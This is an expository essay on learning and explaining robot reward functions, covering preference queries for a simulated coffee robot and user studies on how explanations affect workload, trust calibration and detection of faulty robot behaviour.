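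Before asking the person to compare pairs of routes, the software edits the estimate it learned from the demonstrations. It keeps the weights of well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and pushes the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. Without this edit, it would waste its early questions on correcting mistakes in the estimate. The edit also makes the neglected feature the largest source of uncertainty, so the most informative pairs tend to differ in that feature. The software then displays a message asking the person to focus on that feature when comparing the routes.

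Twelve people tested the method on a simulated coffee robot in a 2×2 design, answering questions with and without the edited estimate and with and without the message. In each of the four conditions, they made ten choices for a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten for one that had neglected the person. All of them started from the same flawed demonstrations by a simulated teacher.

The edited estimate and the message each led to a significantly better reward function (p < 0.001 for both). They helped about equally on their own, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). The message again changed how the software interpreted people's answers, since the software counted only the feature the message named. None of the four conditions separates the effect of this change from the message's effect on the answers themselves.

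This time the message also reduced workload. The table shows average NASA-TLX scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Starting estimate | Without message | With message |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Edited | 25.1 | 17.2 |

The message had a significant effect on workload (p = 0.002), but the edit made no difference. Participants also found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer when they had the message. Comparing two routes on one feature takes less thought than comparing them on four. Participants had no heavy arm to guide, and they rated physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 among people in the Franka study who gave demonstrations with an explanation.

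Participants had no clear favourite, despite the lower workload. The two conditions with the message had better average ranks (2.08 and 2.17, where 1 is best) than the two without it (2.75 and 3.00), but the differences were not significant (p = 0.231). One participant preferred to balance the features themselves, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

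That uncertainty points to a weakness of the method. In simulations with one neglected feature, the message helped at first, but the learned reward function got worse as the questions continued. The software limits the square root of the sum of the squared weights to 1, so raising one weight can force the others down. Suppose the weights for the person and the tilt are both 0.6 and the correct weight for the laptop is 0.5. If many answers about the laptop alone push its weight up to 0.9, the other two, if they stay equal, can be at most 0.31 each. The robot then treats the laptop as almost three times as important as the person, when it should be slightly less important.

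Answers based only on the laptop can't correct this, because they don't show how to balance the laptop against the other features. Merker and colleagues suggest gradually asking the person to consider more features as the robot learns. In the study with people, participants answered only ten questions per task, so it's unclear whether real users would run into the same problem. People who ignore the instruction and keep balancing the features might avoid the problem, but the software would then misinterpret their answers.

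### When the robot names the wrong feature

In both user studies, the message always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen which feature the original demonstrations neglected and had given the software that information. The results therefore show how useful a correct diagnosis is, but a robot in someone's home would have to identify the neglected feature on its own.

The simulations in the follow-up did use the software's own diagnosis. The edited estimate still beat the standard method by an average of 13% after five questions, so an imperfect diagnosis can be useful. But when the software misclassified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded a good weight and was at a disadvantage until people's answers replaced the lost information.

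A wrong message could do more damage with a real owner. Suppose the owner neglected the laptop in the original demonstrations, but the robot's message is about the tilt of the cup. The owner gives new demonstrations that focus on tilt and, like some participants in the Franka study, pays less attention to everything else. The software treats the original demonstrations as if the owner had attended to the laptop, so it takes the varying distances from the laptop as a sign that the owner doesn't care about it. The new demonstrations can't correct this because they have little influence on the laptop's weight. Having heard only about tilt, the owner may assume that the robot has learned the rest. Without a message, the owner might have happened to demonstrate what they wanted around the laptop.

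When the owner chose between two routes, the robot could infer a preference they didn't have. Suppose one route tilts the cup slightly but stays far from the laptop, while the other keeps the cup upright but passes over the laptop. If the owner follows the instruction and thinks only about tilt, they choose the upright cup, and the robot learns nothing new. If they choose the other route to protect the laptop, the software concludes that they like a tilted cup.

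The filter for irrelevant features can also cause errors that don't show up in any message. It keeps the features a typical person would consider necessary, so an owner with an unusual concern, such as a watercolour drying on the table, may never be asked about it. With a full list of features, the owner could at least see that the painting was missing.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters. That question would catch a message about an irrelevant apple, but not the mistaken message about tilt, because the owner does care about tilt and would say so. Showing the robot's current route along with the message might work better, since the owner would see a level cup pass over the laptop.

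## What explanations do to trust

A message that names the wrong feature can also make a robot seem more reliable than it is. The main comparisons of reward explanations can't show how often this happens, because they measured other outcomes. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes only tests of understanding. The abstract of *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* reports results for understanding, workload and subjective ratings, but doesn't mention trust. Sanneman and colleagues studied the trade-off between understanding and workload when explanations use abstractions. Merker and colleagues had people compare routes, but none of their six hypotheses was about trust. Tabrez and colleagues came a little closer by asking whether their Sudoku robot seemed helpful, sociable and intelligent, but a person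 can find a robot helpful without being willing to rely on it.

Habibian and colleagues' dish-stacking task measured something like trust, since people had to decide when the robot was ready to work without further teaching. Most other evidence comes from experiments that explained a robot's policy or individual decisions.

### Why more trust isn't always better

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an experiment on explaining why a software agent did something undesirable. One of its hypotheses was that people who received explanations would trust the agent more. However, an explanation that uncovers a serious fault should lower trust.

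Suppose the coffee robot proposes ten routes, six good and four bad, and its owner accepts nine. The owner's *compliance*, the share of the robot's proposals they accept, is 90%, but the robot is right only 60% of the time. The owner has accepted at least three bad routes, or all four if the one they rejected was good.

Accepting fewer routes doesn't necessarily help, as the table shows.

| What the owner does | Good routes accepted | Bad routes accepted | Correct decisions |
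|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nine, rejects a bad one | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Accepts nine, rejects a good one | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Accepts six at random (average) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Accepts only the six good ones | 6 | 0 | 10 |

If a robot proposes ten routes and six are good, an owner who accepts six at random relies on the robot as often as it is right, but on average makes fewer correct decisions than one who accepts all ten. A useful explanation therefore has to help people tell good routes from bad ones, not just bring their overall trust to the right level.

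The right level of trust also depends on how much harm mistakes do. If the harm from a bad route is more than one and a half times the benefit of a good one, accepting all ten routes is worse than carrying the coffee oneself. An owner with an expensive laptop on the table could sensibly reject most of a robot's routes even if the robot is usually right.

### Measuring trust

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. A common model divides a robot's trustworthiness into ability (whether it is competent), benevolence (whether it acts in the person's interest) and integrity (whether it is honest and follows acceptable principles). Benevolence is closest to the reward function. A coffee robot that gives almost no weight to its owner's safety may be very competent, but the owner still shouldn't trust it.

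Other studies measure behaviour. Compliance is easy to count when a robot makes recommendations. Researchers can also measure reliance by letting people choose between doing a task themselves and delegating it to the robot, with a bonus that depends on the result.

The trust people report can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, used a dual-task test, in which people supervised a robot while doing a task of their own. The test detected changes in trust that the same people didn't report in surveys. Explanations made a difference at first, but the effect faded over repeated trials, so a study with a single short session may overstate how long it lasts. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) adds that existing surveys, designed for trust in people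 or in automation, may miss what is distinctive about teams that combine them.

### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested explanations of single decisions in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, using a trustworthy robot and a less trustworthy one. Participants searched the buildings of a simulated town with a robot scout, which told them whether each building was safe. They could enter with or without protective gear. Putting the gear on took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

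One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict, some also heard how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and others heard what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. Each person kept the same robot for three missions. The analysis covered 140 people.

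The table gives the average results for the faulty robot.

| Measure | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both explanations significantly improved every measure except compliance for the faulty robot. For the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure, and average trust was between 6.18 and 6.57. With explanations, people therefore trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the one that was always right.

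People who heard an explanation reported more trust in the faulty robot, but their decisions suggest that they did not over-trust it. The robot was wrong about 17% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard an explanation did better than that, apparently because they had learned when to ignore the robot, while people who heard only its verdict did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the robot more because the extra information made it more useful.

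The researchers were worried that people who heard the confidence figure felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although the figure gives no information about that. It can prompt someone to put on protective gear, but it can't show them that the camera needs repair. The study measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood, so its results don't show how much anyone knew.

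*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes how the same software could also explain the robot's reward. (A POMDP is a model for making decisions when part of the situation is hidden.) The software calculates the expected reward separately for keeping the teammate alive and for finishing quickly. For each goal, it then picks a ready-made sentence based on whether the expected reward is positive or negative, such as one saying that the gear "will slow you down a little". This is a verbal form of reward decomposition, and it could reveal that a robot's reward gives more weight to speed than to its teammate's survival. Neither experiment gave people this kind of explanation.

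### Explaining a change of plan

A robot may have a good reason for doing something unexpected, but its human partner can't always see that reason. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested whether explaining an unexpected decision would protect trust. In a virtual military mission, 82 people followed a four-legged robot to the site of a helicopter supply drop. During training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. On the real mission, it suddenly left the agreed route before the river came into view.

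The robot gave half of the participants regular spoken updates and said it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the others, it turned without speaking. Some participants in each group then learned that the shortcut had got them there two minutes early. The rest learned that the riverbed was full of quicksand and the mission had failed.

Trust, measured on a seven-point scale, fell after the silent turn but stayed steady after the explained one. The gap between the groups was 1.2 points right after the turn and still 0.8 at the end of the mission. The updates didn't significantly change people's NASA-TLX ratings or how well they counted suspicious barrels along the way, so there was no sign that they added workload. But the updates were only four short messages, much less to take in than a table of weights.

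In the failed missions, the robot's reason was wrong because the riverbed hadn't fully dried. Trust dropped, as it should, but Kox and colleagues found no significant evidence that the benefit of explaining depended on the outcome. The explanation had steadied trust before anyone could check whether it was true. Steady trust is therefore not necessarily well calibrated, though it can keep people from taking over needlessly when the robot is right.

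The explanation improved people's views of the robot's ability and integrity, but had no clear effect on perceived benevolence. This makes sense, since a sentence about a dry river contains little information about what the robot is trying to achieve. An explanation of its reward function might affect perceived benevolence more, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of that.

The robot that explained itself was also the only one that spoke, so its voice may have helped. Kox and colleagues think this unlikely because routine spoken updates had made no difference to trust during training. Participants also had to stay close to the robot, so they couldn't show distrust by taking the bridge.

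Explanations don't always prevent an initial drop in trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot declined to help them immediately. Trust fell about equally whether or not the robot explained its decision, but recovered better over time when it did. A refusal may be harder to excuse than a shortcut because the robot's priorities conflict with the person's request.

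### Whether the type of explanation matters

In these experiments, a robot that explains itself also tells people more than a silent one does, so the reasons themselves may not be what affects trust. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) separates saying what a robot is doing from saying why. In a simulated rescue, 72 people worked with one of four versions of a robot. The silent version spoke only to request necessary help. The transparent version reported its actions and findings, for example that it was "Moving to" an area. The explainable version added reasons, for example that it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults. The adaptive version gave most reasons only once and sent fewer messages when time was short.

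People trusted all three communicative robots more than the silent one, but adding reasons made no significant difference. The researchers measured reliance by how often the robot rescued victims whom the participant had found first. People relied more on the explainable and adaptive robots than on the silent one, but only the adaptive robot had significantly higher reliance than the transparent one. Workload didn't differ significantly among the four versions.

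A questionnaire alone would have missed the difference in reliance. The difference probably reflects better coordination, because a person who knows that the robot is going to rescue a victim can leave that victim to it. But the robot was slow rather than unreliable, so the experiment couldn't show whether reasons help people catch mistakes. Knowing what the robot was doing significantly predicted the team's performance, but trust didn't.

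*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared more types of explanation and used an adviser that was often wrong. In an online study, 286 people answered questions about short stories with advice from a virtual agent, shown in pictures as a robot. In the main part, the agent was wrong on five of 14 questions, about as reliable as the coffee robot with six good routes in ten. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation for the agent's answers, including similar past cases, a flow chart, probabilities and the importance of each feature, and an eighth group saw none.

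Neither trust nor compliance differed significantly between the groups. Average trust scores ranged from 60.5 to 66.2, with 63.1 for people who saw no explanation. Feature importance explanations, the type most like a list of reward weights, averaged 61.8. People accepted right and wrong advice about equally often whatever explanation they saw.

The design made mistakes hard to catch. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when the agent was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. Participants also heard that a different agent advised them on each question, so they had little chance to learn when a particular agent was likely to fail. The faulty scout's confidence, by contrast, tended to fall when its sensors disagreed, which gave people a cue they could learn from.

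Even so, people who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.56). *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) also found a strong correlation between satisfaction with a robot's explanations and trust in it, whichever of three kinds of explanation people received. These correlations don't show that better explanations create trust, since some people may rate everything about a robot more highly. Silva and colleagues found no difference in trust when they assigned the explanations at random.

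### Judging whether a robot has improved

Someone who teaches a robot has to decide again after every update whether to trust it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested four ways of presenting an update, three of which showed the old and new policies side by side. Their 280 participants corrected a program that collected coloured balls on a grid with lava. The participants knew the scoring rule, which gave 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step.

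In each of five rounds, participants watched the program play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The software then searched a set of already trained policies for the one that best matched their corrections. One group was only told that the program had been updated, and the new policy took over automatically. The others watched the old and new policies play and chose which to keep. The policies played on the board the participants had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the paper calls a *salient contrast*.

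The table compares the corrected board with the salient contrast.

| Measure | Corrected board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised an improvement on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Recognised an update that was harmful across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Felt the explanation showed the effect of their feedback (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.55 |

People who watched the corrected board again could see that the program had followed their advice there, but they usually didn't notice when the update made the program worse overall. Overall satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly between the groups, so it would have been a poor guide to which explanation protected people from bad updates.

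After the last round, participants chose whether they or the program would play a game for a bonus. More people delegated to the program after seeing salient contrasts than after seeing random boards (p = 0.02), but the salient-contrast group didn't differ significantly from the other two groups. It was the only group in which people who delegated had significantly better programs than those who played themselves. This is better evidence of calibrated trust than the delegation rate, and it means the higher trust was an improvement.

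This method would be harder to use with a home robot. Solomon and colleagues used the correct scoring rule to choose the contrasting boards, but a robot that is still learning what its owner wants doesn't have that rule. Using the learned rule instead could leave out the scenes that would expose an error, as HIGHLIGHTS can. Choosing scenes where the old and new routes look most different would avoid this problem, but might also pick out differences that don't matter.

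### Can a simplified explanation hide a fault?

Suppose the coffee robot has learned a weight of +1 for tilting the cup instead of −5, while its other five weights are correct. On route B, it would gain 0.7 in reward by raising the total tilt from 0.2 to 0.9. The full list shows "+1 × tilt of the cup", which should alarm any owner who reads that far. The two-feature subset shows only −8 for closeness to the person and −6 for closeness to the laptop. It would show the same weights for a robot without the fault, so it gives an owner equal reason to trust either robot.

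The abstraction is harder to judge. It averages the weights for tilt and jerk, so "unsteadiness" gets −1 instead of −4. A careful owner may think −1 is too small a penalty, but the minus sign still suggests that the robot loses reward for spilling coffee, when it is actually rewarded for tilting the cup.

None of the experiments described here tested whether people's reliance on a robot with a faulty reward function depends on how much of that function they see. The closest evidence is from Solomon and colleagues, who showed people an accurate but incomplete replay of one familiar board. People failed to recognise more than half of the harmful updates. The scout's confidence figure also gave people a feeling of understanding with little to support it. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree with a decision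 tool when it came with an explanation, even if the tool was wrong. Silva and colleagues found no such increase in compliance in their own study, so explanations don't always have this effect.

Defenders of simplified explanations can reply that complete ones also mislead people. Lee's bar graph of weights gave people false confidence, and most people who saw Anderson and colleagues' reward bars missed the program's fault. A short explanation can also improve decisions without revealing the cause of a problem, as the scout's confidence figure did.

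That last argument is weaker for faults in the reward. The scout's confidence was informative because readings from a broken camera sometimes conflicted with those from a working microphone. A wrong weight in the reward needn't cause such a conflict. The coffee robot could be entirely certain that tilting the cup earns reward, so reporting its confidence would only reassure the owner.

Designers can simplify an explanation without hiding the most dangerous errors. The software could keep weights with opposite signs separate, which would have prevented tilt and jerk from being merged. It could also always show the features whose errors would do the most harm, even if their learned weights are small, and let the owner open the full list before leaving the robot alone. These measures still require someone to know which features matter and which signs to expect.

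An experiment could test these explanations by giving each person a robot with or without the tilt fault, along with the full list, the subset or the abstraction. Each person would then accept or reject the same ten routes, some of which tip the cup. A good explanation would lead people to reject those routes but accept the safe ones.
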